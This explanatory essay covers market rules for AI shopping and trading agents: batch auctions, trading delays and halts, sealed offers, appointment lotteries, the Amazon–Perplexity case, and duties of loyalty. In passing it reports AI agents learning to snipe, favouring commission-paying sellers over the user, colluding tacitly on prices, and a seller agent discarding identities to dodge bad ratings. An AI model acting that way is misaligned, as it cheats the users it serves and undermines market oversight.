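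Citadel Securities is a large market maker and has an interest in continuous trading. Batch auctions have no quoted spread, so it used two-minute price volatility as a stand-in. Citadel Securities estimates that investors saved between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year, or 0.08 to 0.2 basis points of the value traded. That is less than 1% of the average spread in Indriawan and colleagues' sample, which was about 22 basis points. The reported 15% rise in volume is also closer to 8% in relative terms, because trading grew by 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, and 1.95 divided by 1.80 is about 1.08. This is close to the other study's figure.

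The deeper order book is harder to dismiss, because Indriawan and colleagues looked only at the best prices. Batching also seems to have served small companies worse than large ones. According to Aldridge, a 2026 study by Lee, Riccò and Wang found that the switch away from batching clearly improved liquidity and price accuracy for small and medium-sized companies but made little difference to price accuracy for large ones. Faster traders got more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller shares lost more than before.

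All these studies have to separate the effect of the switch from that of the start of the pandemic. They also concern a five-second interval, which is fifty times as long as a tenth of a second. Twu and Wang (*Call auction frequency and market quality*, 2018) found that the Taiwanese market had improved earlier, when the exchange cut the interval from 25 seconds to 5. The evidence therefore counts against slow batches, especially for thinly traded shares, but supports the claim that batches reduce sniping in heavily traded ones. It can't show whether a much shorter interval would keep the benefit without the drawbacks.

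### Europe's periodic auctions

European exchanges run much faster batch auctions alongside continuous trading. ESMA's *Call for Evidence on Periodic Auctions* (2019), a report by the EU's securities regulator, puts their average length at a tenth of a second. Most of these auctions start when somebody submits an order or when the system finds a possible match, rather than at scheduled times.

The early growth of periodic auctions owed a lot to another rule. In March 2018, regulators suspended much "dark" trading, in which orders stay hidden until they trade. Periodic auctions' share of trading on EU venues rose from about 0.5% that January to 2.4% in August, then settled near 1.7% after the first suspensions ended. By April 2026, they accounted for 13% of European share trading, against 52% for continuous trading, according to Virtu's *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026). The 2018 and 2026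 figures may be based on different definitions of total trading, but ESMA (2026) also reports that trading moved away from visible continuous markets between 2022 and 2025.

These auctions are a poor test of the original proposal because they mostly take their prices from other markets. Aldridge cites ESMA's finding that 99.9% of orders were tied to an outside reference price and about 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's quotes. If every exchange did this, there would be no outside price to use. ESMA is now asking again whether the auctions contribute to price formation, according to Linklaters' *ESMA launches call for evidence on the structure of European equity*.

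Zhang and Ibikunle (2023), in *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, used the dark-trading restrictions to study the auctions' effects. More trading in periodic auctions was associated with lower liquidity and less accurate prices, but also with smaller losses to better-informed or faster traders. The smaller losses match Taiwan's result. The harm may come partly from splitting trade between two kinds of market. An exchange that cleared all trades in batches would avoid that split.

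### Delaying everyone, or only the snipers

An exchange can delay orders, which looks simpler than running an auction. The American exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds by sending it through a 38-mile coil of cable. Messages leave the coil in the sequence they entered, so a sniper whose order arrives before a market maker's cancellation still wins.

The delay helps because IEX offers "pegged" orders, whose price follows the best quotes on other exchanges. When those quotes change, IEX's computer updates the pegged orders while the snipers' messages are still in the cable. Traders who post fixed prices don't get this protection.

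Edwin Hu, an economist at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), studied shares as they moved onto the new exchange in 2016. He found that market quality improved, if anything, despite a common fear that a delay would confuse prices elsewhere. But IEX handled only about 2% of American share trading, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if every exchange had a delay.

An asymmetric delay applies only to orders that would take a standing offer. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying such orders by a random one to three milliseconds. Orders that only added a new offer skipped the delay if they were large enough. The delay gave market makers time to cancel their offers.

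Market makers could also use the delay to withdraw offers they no longer liked. If an investor buys on several exchanges at once, market makers on the delayed exchange can see the other purchases and withdraw their offers before the order reaches them. Haoming Chen and co-authors found that the delay helped market makers on Alpha but raised trading costs in the Canadian market as a whole. Researchers at the Bank of Canada found no measurable effect on market-wide costs. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes the effect of the delay hard to isolate. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar plan by the exchange operator Cboe to delay liquidity-taking orders by four milliseconds, because Cboe hadn't shown that the unequal treatment was fair.

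Online shops rarely need such a delay, since many can cancel a mispriced order before it ships. The Canadian objection also applies, because a shop could use this right to cancel good deals whenever its costs rise. A marketplace could allow cancellations only for obvious errors, such as a price less than half the previous day's.

### Halts and price bands

After the 2010 flash crash, in which a five-second pause gave buyers time to return, American regulators introduced pauses for individual shares. Since 2013 each share has also had a price band, and nobody can trade outside it. For large companies, the band is usually 5% either side of the share's recent average price. If the price is stuck at the edge for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The Taiwan Monthly describes a similar rule in Taiwan, where the exchange postpones matching when a share's next price would be more than 3.5%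 from its average over the previous five minutes.

Price bands and trading pauses have a mixed record. Bands prevent trades at a penny like those of 2010, but on August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many were funds that hold baskets of shares, which traders struggled to value while some of those shares weren't trading. A pause in one product can therefore disrupt others that depend on its price.

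America also halts trading across the whole stock market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those days without them.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, shares fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour. Within minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7%. The regulator dropped the rule after four trading days.

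Anyone who expects a closure has a reason to sell before it, and their selling brings it closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In a theoretical model by Hui Chen and co-authors, the prospect of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile near the threshold. China's thresholds made the problem worse, because after the first halt the market was only two percentage points from closing for the day. The American thresholds are 7% and 13%, and for most of the day reaching either one brings only a short pause.

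Batching orders can be a milder way to slow trading, but the interval has to be longer than the one that stops sniping. In *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan took the orders from a continuous market and matched them in batches. One-second batches gave nearly the same trades and prices as continuous trading, while one-minute batches made crashes much less severe. The calculation used the same orders in each version, so it doesn't account for how traders would respond to slower trading.

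### Hiding orders until the price is set

Sealed orders protect against order anticipation. In the earlier blockchain example, a front-runner made $54.73 by trading just before and just after a user's purchase. If all three trades had settled in one batch at one price, the front-runner would have gained nothing.

Grouping trades doesn't eliminate the first-mover's profit unless all trades in a group get the same price. Ethereum, a large public blockchain, assembles transactions into blocks every 12 seconds. As Aldridge observes, this resembles a batch auction, but trades against a pool still go through one after another at different prices, so whoever builds the block gets the first-mover's profit.

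Encryption can also hide the order itself. The user submits an encrypted order, and the key holders decrypt it only after the network has fixed its place in the sequence, when nobody can get ahead of it. Users have to trust the key holders not to collude to decrypt orders early. If users hold their own keys instead, they can refuse to reveal an order when the price has moved against them, so such systems usually require a deposit.

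Another method is to ask competing firms for private bids to fill a trade. Aldridge cites measurements on two large platforms, where this method improved prices by an average of 4 to 5 basis points, or about 45 cents on $1,000. Most of the gain came from finding more liquidity for larger trades, so the figure doesn't measure how much front-running the method prevented.

In Aldridge's model, a market with hidden orders ranks above one with visible orders, which ranks above batch auctions. Aldridge works for a company that is developing a hidden-order market. In the model's main simulation, the visible market produces 52% more welfare than the batch auction, partly because batches make urgent traders wait, though a wait of a tenth of a second would do most people little harm.

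Hiding single orders also doesn't stop others from inferring a large fund's plans from hours of price movements.

### Collecting offers for a shopper

Agents that accept the first acceptable offer need a different rule. A marketplace, or the agent's maker alone, can set a fixed window for sellers to submit offers and prevent the agent from paying until the window closes. If sellers can't see each other's offers, a slow seller has the same chance as a fast one.

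Suppose a user will pay up to $120 for shoes, and each shop's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $80 to $120. Each shop knows its own cost c and submits one sealed offer, and the cheapest wins. With n shops, each one's most profitable offer is

c + (120 − c)/n.

The user then pays 80 + 80/(n + 1) dollars on average, which is $100 with three shops, $90 with seven and $85 with fifteen. A window long enough for seven replies instead of three saves her $10, but the next eight replies together save only $5.

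Sealing the offers helps mainly because rivals can't easily punish discounts they don't see. For the same reason, the marketplace shouldn't publish the losing offers afterwards. Sealing doesn't by itself lower the average price the user pays. In open bidding, the shop with the lowest cost would stop just below the second-lowest cost, and the user would pay the same on average.

Asking all the shops at once also helps. In the bond market, a seller who approaches dealers one by one can get worse prices later, because dealers infer that others have turned the bond down. But Aldridge reports that customers of one kind of credit contract typically ask only a few dealers. Asking many reveals the customer's plans to all of them, and a dealer who wins against many rivals worries that it has misjudged the value. Misjudging the value is less of a problem with new shoes, because each shop knows their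 cost.

If offers are visible, sellers will wait until the last moment so that nobody can undercut them. *Apple, Alphabet data show why periodic auctions may be the future*, a research excerpt on HackerNoon, proposes a random closing time, which encourages strategic traders to submit earlier. With sealed offers, a fixed closing time works well enough, provided every seller has time to reply.

### Drawing lots for scarce appointments

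When buyers compete for something scarce, the window has to apply to them. Rustamdjan Hakimov, C.-Philipp Heller, Dorothea Kübler and Morimitsu Kurino studied an example in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (2021). Public offices in many countries give free appointments, such as those for visas or passports, to whoever books first. Scalpers use fast programs to book these appointments and then sell them.

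Putting a name on each appointment doesn't prevent scalping. The scalper books under an invented name, finds a customer, cancels, and rebooks the slot in the customer's name before anyone else notices it is free.

Hakimov and co-authors propose collecting applications over a period, such as a day, and drawing lots if there are more applications than slots. A scalper can still win slots under invented names but can't pass them to a customer, because cancelled slots go into the next draw, where the customer has the same chance as anyone else. Their theory predicts that scalpers will stay out, and in their laboratory experiments scalping was profitable under the first-come rule but not under the batch rule.

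User agents make this reform more pressing, because an agent can watch a booking page all night for one person, as the scalper's program does for many. The draw also needs a reliable identity check. Suppose 400 people apply for 100 slots, so each has a 25% chance. If one user's agent submits 100 applications under different names, and the office would let her use a slot won under any of them, she is almost certain to get one.

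Neither a draw nor a race accounts for how urgently people need an appointment, but an office can set aside some slots for emergencies under either rule. A draw works for concert tickets only if each ticket stays tied to the winner, because people who could resell a ticket would have a reason to enter even if they didn't want to go.

### Limits on repricing, spending and switching

A limit on repricing addresses the advantage of a seller that can always respond to its rivals. In the earlier example, the shop that changed its price weekly charged $95, and the shop that changed its price hourly charged $92.50. If both had to set their prices at the same moment and keep them for a day, each would go back to $90.

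Limiting how often sellers can reprice wouldn't stop tacit collusion. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, have to submit the next day's price in advance and keep it for 24 hours, and the government publishes all the prices. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that the stations still learned, over several years, to coordinate on higher margins, with BP leading and prices jumping regularly each week. Public prices made it easy for the other stations to follow BP. A repricing limit also leaves shops with outdated prices when costs change, or with unsold food at closing time.

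Pausing an agent's spending can limit the damage when it goes wrong. The safest trigger is the agent's own behavior, such as spending more than $500 in an hour or placing the same order three times. Such a pause doesn't depend on what other users do, so nobody gains by trading before it starts.

A pause on switching is riskier if it starts once enough customers have left. American money market funds, which many savers use like bank accounts, had a rule of this kind. From 2016, certain funds could restrict withdrawals when their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. Lei Li and co-authors found that in March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds closer to that threshold. The SEC removed the link between the threshold and withdrawal restrictions in 2023.

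The batch principle suggests a better design, in which a bank pays every customer the same percentage of their request each day. Suppose agents ask a bank to transfer out $2 billion in one day, and it can pay $200 million a day without selling assets at a loss. If it pays every customer 10% of their request each day, the first request of the morning has no advantage over the last. Customers still have a reason to ask a day earlier than everyone else, and households that need their money for rent would need an exemption.

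### Why venues may keep the worse rule

An exchange earns fees on each trade, so it may prefer a rule that increases trading even if investors pay more. In Taiwan, trading volume and trading costs both rose in the largest companies' shares. The Taiwan Monthly's *Future work plans of the TWSE*, a publication of the exchange, called the rule change a remarkable achievement and credited it with raising the value of trading by more than 80%, but Hong Kong's trading had grown by 80% without such a change.

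Eric Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim give a stronger reason in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*. American exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they earn little from them. They profit by selling speed, through fast data feeds and space for customers' computers next to their own. Batch auctions would make both much less valuable.

A new exchange with no such income could introduce batches and attract traders by lowering their costs. If it succeeded, the others could copy it, competition would drive its fees down too, and it might never recover the expense of launching. Each exchange therefore has reason to keep the current rule, even though investors would gain from changing it. Budish and co-authors suggest that a small intervention by a regulator may be enough, such as lowering the cost of entry or temporarily protecting the first adopter from imitation.

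Later events fit this account fairly well. Indriawan and colleagues note that by 2021 Cboe was the only American operator with approval for batch auctions, on one of its smaller exchanges and alongside continuous trading. The growth of these auctions in Europe suggests that exchanges do adopt them when customers have another reason to want them.

Online marketplaces have a similar conflict. A marketplace that sells prominent positions to advertisers would lose income if agents collected every offer and ignored the order of the list. But an agent's maker can introduce a window for offers without the marketplace's consent, as long as the marketplace lets the agent see the offers.

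### Market rules as a layer of alignment

Inverso and colleagues argue that these choices belong to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. An agent that learns from its results will learn whatever the market rewards. If the rules reward sniping, it may learn to snipe even if nobody asked it to. Training each agent to behave better may not be enough while rivals profit from sniping. They therefore want designers to treat the rules for entering, ranking and matching orders as a layer of alignment beneath the agents.

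They also want those rules written in a precise mathematical form, so that software can prove certain properties before the market opens, for example that a lower bid never beats a higher one. Simulations, by contrast, only sample what might happen. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets*, calculate that three agents with four actions each can act in about 34,000 different sequences. By the same formula, four agents with five actions each can act in nearly 12 billion.

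The argument about incentives is persuasive, and Gode and Sunder's results with random traders support the idea that trading rules can produce much of a market's efficiency. But the paper is a position paper without experiments, and a proof about matching doesn't show how agents will respond.

Good rules also can't make an agent loyal to its user. Even in a sealed auction that runs perfectly, an agent may buy the wrong shoes or favor a seller that pays the agent's maker. To measure how much the rules contribute, an experimenter could have the same learning agents trade under continuous and batch rules and compare how much they spend on speed and how much surplus their users keep.

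## Setting rules for access, conduct and proof

Trading rules can't help a user if a shop refuses to admit her agent, or if the agent is working for somebody else. They also give her no way to check whether a shop kept its promise about how it sets prices. Laws and contracts have to deal with these problems.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the Comet browser, which has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop. The letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), accused the company of refusing to operate transparently and of entering the store covertly. Amazon sued a few days later and, according to Payments Dive, alleged that Comet posed as Google's Chrome browser, put customer data at risk and kept users from shopping for the best prices.

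Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both. She ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon and destroy the data they had collected, but the appeals court suspended her order until it could rule, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

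On August 4 the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw the order out. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical facts behind the decision. Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one accessing Amazon. On September 10 it left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

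The ruling gives agents only limited protection. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out that the court limited it to the meaning of "access" in the hacking law and to the facts before it. Perplexity may still be liable on other grounds, and according to a footnote, Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling does not oblige Amazon to let agents in. Courts might also treat an agent differently if it runs on its maker's servers, because the maker's computers would then contact the shop directly.

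If the user is the one accessing Amazon, she may also be the one breaking its rules. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this possibility in comments published with McCarthy's article, and asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against its own customers.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. When it blocked Meta's Muse in September, users saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". At about the same time, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

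### Which of the sellers' reasons hold up

Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, scrapes account data and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

The security concerns are reasonable, but a shop can address most of them without excluding every outside agent. Walmart's Agent Profiles, announced in October, let a customer register each assistant separately in her account. The agent's purchases are listed separately from her own, and she can delete its profile at any time. Walmart compares this to adding an authorised user to a credit card, according to The Straits Times. A shop that knows which agent placed an order can trace fraud to that agent and block it without blocking others.

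Advertising is harder to settle. According to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*, Amazon's advertising income depends partly on shoppers starting their product searches on its site, and agents could end that habit. Perplexity says Amazon sued to protect its advertising and upselling. Even if that's true, users have some stake in the outcome, because advertising income may help pay for low prices or cheap delivery, as hidden fees kept the daily rate low in the car rental example.

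A shop could recover the loss with a published fee. If it loses $1 in advertising revenue on each order placed by an agent, a $1 fee leaves it no worse off, and the agent can include the fee when it compares prices. But a large marketplace could set the fee at $20 to keep agents out, so somebody would have to check the fee against the actual loss.

### The case for a right to digital help

In *Consumer Agents*, Van Loo argues that the law should protect access. American laws passed between 1935 and 1940 gave workers help from unions and put special duties on investment advisers. Consumer law instead concentrated on policing sellers and largely ignored third parties who might help consumers. Businesses have since used lawsuits and technical barriers against such helpers. One of these helpers, the app Block Party, let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet.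 It closed after Twitter ended its free access.

Van Loo argues that regulators can't write a rule for every trick that makes people overpay, whereas an agent can check the final price at every shop. The law would have to remove the barriers to such agents and make sure they are loyal. Some of the necessary law already exists. California requires businesses to give consumers their data in a form that other companies' software can read, and federal law makes card issuers investigate disputed charges.

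European payments law shows what a right of access could look like. Under a 2015 EU directive, banks must let a licensed payment company start a payment from a customer's account with the customer's consent. The company must identify itself to the bank each time and carry insurance or a similar guarantee. The bank can refuse the company access for objective reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access, but not to keep the customer on its own app.

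A similar rule for shopping would address Amazon's complaint about hidden agents and still prevent a blanket ban on agents. It should probably apply only to the largest marketplaces, because a small shop may not be able to afford a separate connection for agents, and its customers can easily go elsewhere. The rule should also cover cancellations and returns. In Huang and Xiao's measurements, an agent that could otherwise cancel an unwanted add-on mostly failed when the seller accepted cancellations only by phone.

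The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Amazon's marketplace, among others, to give users and the companies they authorise continuous access to the users' own data. An agent could use this access to read a shopping history, but the duty doesn't require Amazon to accept the agent's orders, so it wouldn't have preserved Muse's access to the store.

### Who the agent works for

An agent with full access may still favour sellers that pay its maker. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $120 to the user. Shop A sells them for $90 and pays no commission, while Shop B charges $100 and pays the agent's maker $6. If the agent buys from B, the user loses $10 so that the maker can earn $6. She probably won't notice, because she still paid less than $120 and never saw A's offer.

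A subscription removes the commission, but some conflict of interest remains because the agent's maker earns the same whether or not the agent finds the $90 pair, and pays more for computing when the search is thorough. A marketplace's own agent has a stronger conflict, since the marketplace profits when the search ends on its site. Such an agent is closer to a shop assistant than to a buyer's representative, and should be labelled accordingly.

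The law already imposes several kinds of duty on people who act for others. They would treat the two shops differently:

| Duty | What it requires | Can the agent buy from shop B? |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | No false or misleading statements | Yes, if it doesn't suggest that B is the cheapest |
| Disclosure | Telling the user about the $6 | Yes, once it has told her |
| Best execution | Reasonable effort to get the best terms available | No, unless B's delivery or returns are worth the extra $10 |
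| Fiduciary duty | Putting the user's interests first | No, and it may have to refuse the commission or get her informed consent |

The duty of best execution comes from share trading. The American brokerage regulator FINRA requires brokers to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market, so that the customer's price is as favourable as conditions allow. The duty matters because trading firms often pay brokers to send them orders, which is called payment for order flow. In 2020 the brokerage Robinhood agreed to pay $65 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without admitting or denying them. The SEC found that Robinhood's customers had received worse prices, which cost them $34.1 million even after their savings on commissions. Brokers had been required to disclose such payments for years, so disclosure alone evidently doesn't prevent this kind of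 loss. The EU has banned the payments, with the last national exemption ending in June 2026.

Regulators could calculate Robinhood's effect because one share of a stock is the same as another and other brokers' prices were on record. In shopping, a best-execution duty would work well for identical products, where the agent can compare total price, delivery and return terms. Products that differ, such as two pairs of shoes, are harder to compare, so the duty could instead require the agent to keep a record of the offers it considered and why it rejected any of them. An auditor could then check a sample of these records.

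An agent's maker can also hide commissions from the model that chooses. But if the maker trains the model on the company's revenue, the model can still learn which shops pay commissions. To check for this, the maker could switch commissions on and off for randomly chosen shops and retrain the model each time. If purchases shift toward the shops that are paying commissions, the agent isn't loyal to its user.

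Van Loo suggests holding some agents to a higher standard, such as a fiduciary duty, because people may trust them too much and be unable to judge their performance. Best execution seems a better minimum for everyday shopping because it is easier to check than general loyalty and still rules out the $10 loss.

### Two fair rules that block a sale

Suppose the user's agent is loyal and the shop has promised to price fairly. They can still fail to trade, as Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows. The shop promises to leave the buyer 20% of what the product is worth to her, and her agent has orders to accept nothing less than 20%. Each side applies the percentage to its own estimate:

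- The seller algorithm estimates the value at $110, so it offers 80% of that, or $88.
- The user agent estimates the value at $100, so it will pay at most $80.

There is no sale, even if the product cost the shop only $50. In general, if the seller promises a share η of its estimate m(S), and the buyer demands a share σ of its estimate m(B), they trade only if

(1 − η)·m(S) ≤ (1 − σ)·m(B).

If η and σ are equal, a sale fails whenever the seller's estimate is higher. If the two estimates were swapped, the shop would offer $80, the agent would pay up to $88, and the sale would go through.

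Proof can rescue the sale only if it changes the agent's estimate of what the shoes are worth. The shop could prove which rule it followed, for example by lodging its pricing program with an auditor who confirms that the $88 came from it. This would show that the shop kept its promise, but the agent would still value the shoes at $100 and refuse. The shop could instead prove what it knows about the shoes, for instance with test results showing that they last longer than others. If both sides then settled on an estimate of $106, the shop's offer and the agent's limit would both be $84.80, and they could trade.

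If the buyer demands 25% and the seller promises only 20%, no proof will help, because the two sides want different splits.

#### When proof helps both sides

Proof that a seller follows a restrained rule can make everyone better off. In one of Xie's examples, scaled up here to dollars, a product is worth either $100 or $300 to the user and costs the seller nothing. The seller can always charge a low price that every user agent will accept, or sometimes charge a high price that only some will pay. User agents can demand 25% of the value or only 5%.

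When the seller can't prove its restraint, it sometimes charges the high price, and users have their agents demand 25%. When the seller can prove its restraint, it keeps its prices low enough for everyone, and users lower their demand to 5%. By Xie's formulas, sales then rise from 76% of cases to 100%, the seller's average revenue rises from $85 to $104, and the user's average gain rises from $47 to $56.

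The example shows that this can happen, but not that it is likely. Demanding 25% also has a cost for the user, such as the trouble of setting up the agent and the good deals it wrongly rejects. Users relax their demand only if that cost is between about $22.00 and $22.80. Below that range they keep demanding 25% even with proof, and above it they demand only 5% from the start.

#### When proof helps the seller take more

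Proof of what the seller knows can leave the user worse off. Suppose an online course is equally likely to be worth $50 or $150 to the user and costs nothing to supply. As in another of Xie's examples, the seller algorithm's information indicates the right value 78% of the time, and the user agent's does so 72% of the time. The agent insists on keeping 20% of its own estimate of that value.

If the seller can't prove anything and charges everyone the same price, it earns the most at $62.40, which every agent accepts. Now suppose it can prove what its information says, and sets a different price for each case:

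| | No proof | With proof |
|---|---|---|
| Price when the seller's information points to $150 | $62.40 | $86.37 |
| Price when it points to $50 | $62.40 | $47.91 |
| Seller's average revenue | $62.40 | $67.14 |
| User's average gain | $37.60 | $32.86 |

All the sales go through with or without the proof, so it creates no new surplus. It only leads the agent to accept a high price when the seller has reason to think the course is valuable. Some users pay less, but on average users lose $4.74. Proof of this kind helps users when it makes possible sales that would have failed, but it mostly helps the seller when users would have bought anyway.

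Sellers won't reliably offer the right kind of proof. Xie finds that they may provide too little when much of the benefit goes to buyers, who no longer have to check for themselves, and too much when it helps sellers extract more from buyers. A market operator could require proof of the pricing rule as a condition of entry and allow proof of the seller's estimate only when the user agent asks for it.

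A claim about a price may depend on evidence of what the shop authorised, which data the program used and whether the approved program really ran. Weak evidence for any of these weakens the whole claim. Xie's benchmark multiplies the coverage of the three proofs, so if each covers 90% of cases, only about 73% are fully covered. Even an accurate proof that the shop followed its rule doesn't show that the rule is fair.

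Reputation can fill part of the gap. In Xie's model, an excessive offer counts against the seller even if the agent rejects it, so a seller that expects many more sales has reason not to make one. But this only works if the agent can recognise the seller next time. In Agent Bazaar, the dishonest seller replaced its identities when their ratings fell.

### What the rules on pricing would have caught

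A complete ban on personalised prices would hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. Xie cites a study by Dubé and Misra, which estimated that personalised prices would raise a company's profit by 19% compared with its best single price and cut consumers' total surplus by 23%. Yet more than 60% of the customers would have paid less. Most lawmakers have so far preferred to require disclosure. However, the Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would ban prices based on surveillance of individuals.

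The main laws cover quite different parts of the problem:

| Law | Would have caught | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | A shop that secretly uses a customer's data to charge her more | The higher price, once the shop discloses the practice |
| California's Assembly Bill 325 | Sellers who agree to use the same price-matching software | Programs that learn separately to keep prices high |
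| The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fees | Mandatory ticket fees shown only at the end | The rental company's fees |
| The EU's Consumer Rights Directive | Undisclosed personalised prices, and the rental add-on selected by default | The higher price, once disclosed |
| The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Mandatory fees left out of the advertised price | Personalised prices, unless hiding them counts as misleading |

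Since November 2025, New York law has required sellers to state next to a personalised price, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1,000. The EU has required a similar notice since 2022. Neither notice has to show what other customers pay, so shoppers who see one on every website will probably start to ignore it.

An agent could make better use of the notice than a person could, because it can read every one and respond by checking another shop or asking again without logging in. The notice would be more useful if it also gave the price without personal data. An agent told "$104, or $96 without your data" could choose $96. But New York's law might not require a notice from a shop that charged everyone using a particular agent $8 more, since the law covers data linked to a specific consumer or device. The paired test for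 leaks could help find shops that personalise prices without saying so.

The EU directive also entitles a customer to a refund of any extra that the seller selected by default, and British regulations from 2013 have the same rule. This rule would have applied to the add-on in Huang and Xiao's rental market, but not to the refuelling charge, which customers incurred by returning the car without a full tank. The American fee rule covers only event tickets and short-term lodging. The British Act covers mandatory fees on most consumer products, and the competition regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

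None of these laws covers tacit collusion. American, EU and British competition law generally requires some agreement or coordination between sellers. Two language models that each read their rival's prices and keep their own high may involve neither. California's law is broader for software shared by several sellers, but it still requires either an agreement or pressure on a seller to adopt the recommended price. In the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, the software only offered both sellers the same matching rule, so the law would probably have allowed it.

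There is less law on buying agents. American federal law accepts contracts made by software, provided the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. A user whose agent orders orange shoes by mistake may therefore have to rely on the shop's returns policy. In the EU and the UK, she can usually cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days, regardless of who or what made the mistake. Exceptions include hotel rooms and rental cars booked for specific dates.

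The EU's AI Act requires AI systems to let people know that they are dealing with AI, but it doesn't require a user's agent to identify itself to a shop's software. Failure to do so was one of Amazon's main complaints. The Consumer Rights Directive predates shopping agents and doesn't specify whether a notice shown to an agent counts as informing its user. Until lawmakers settle that, an agent's maker can have the agent show its user any notice about personalised pricing before it pays.
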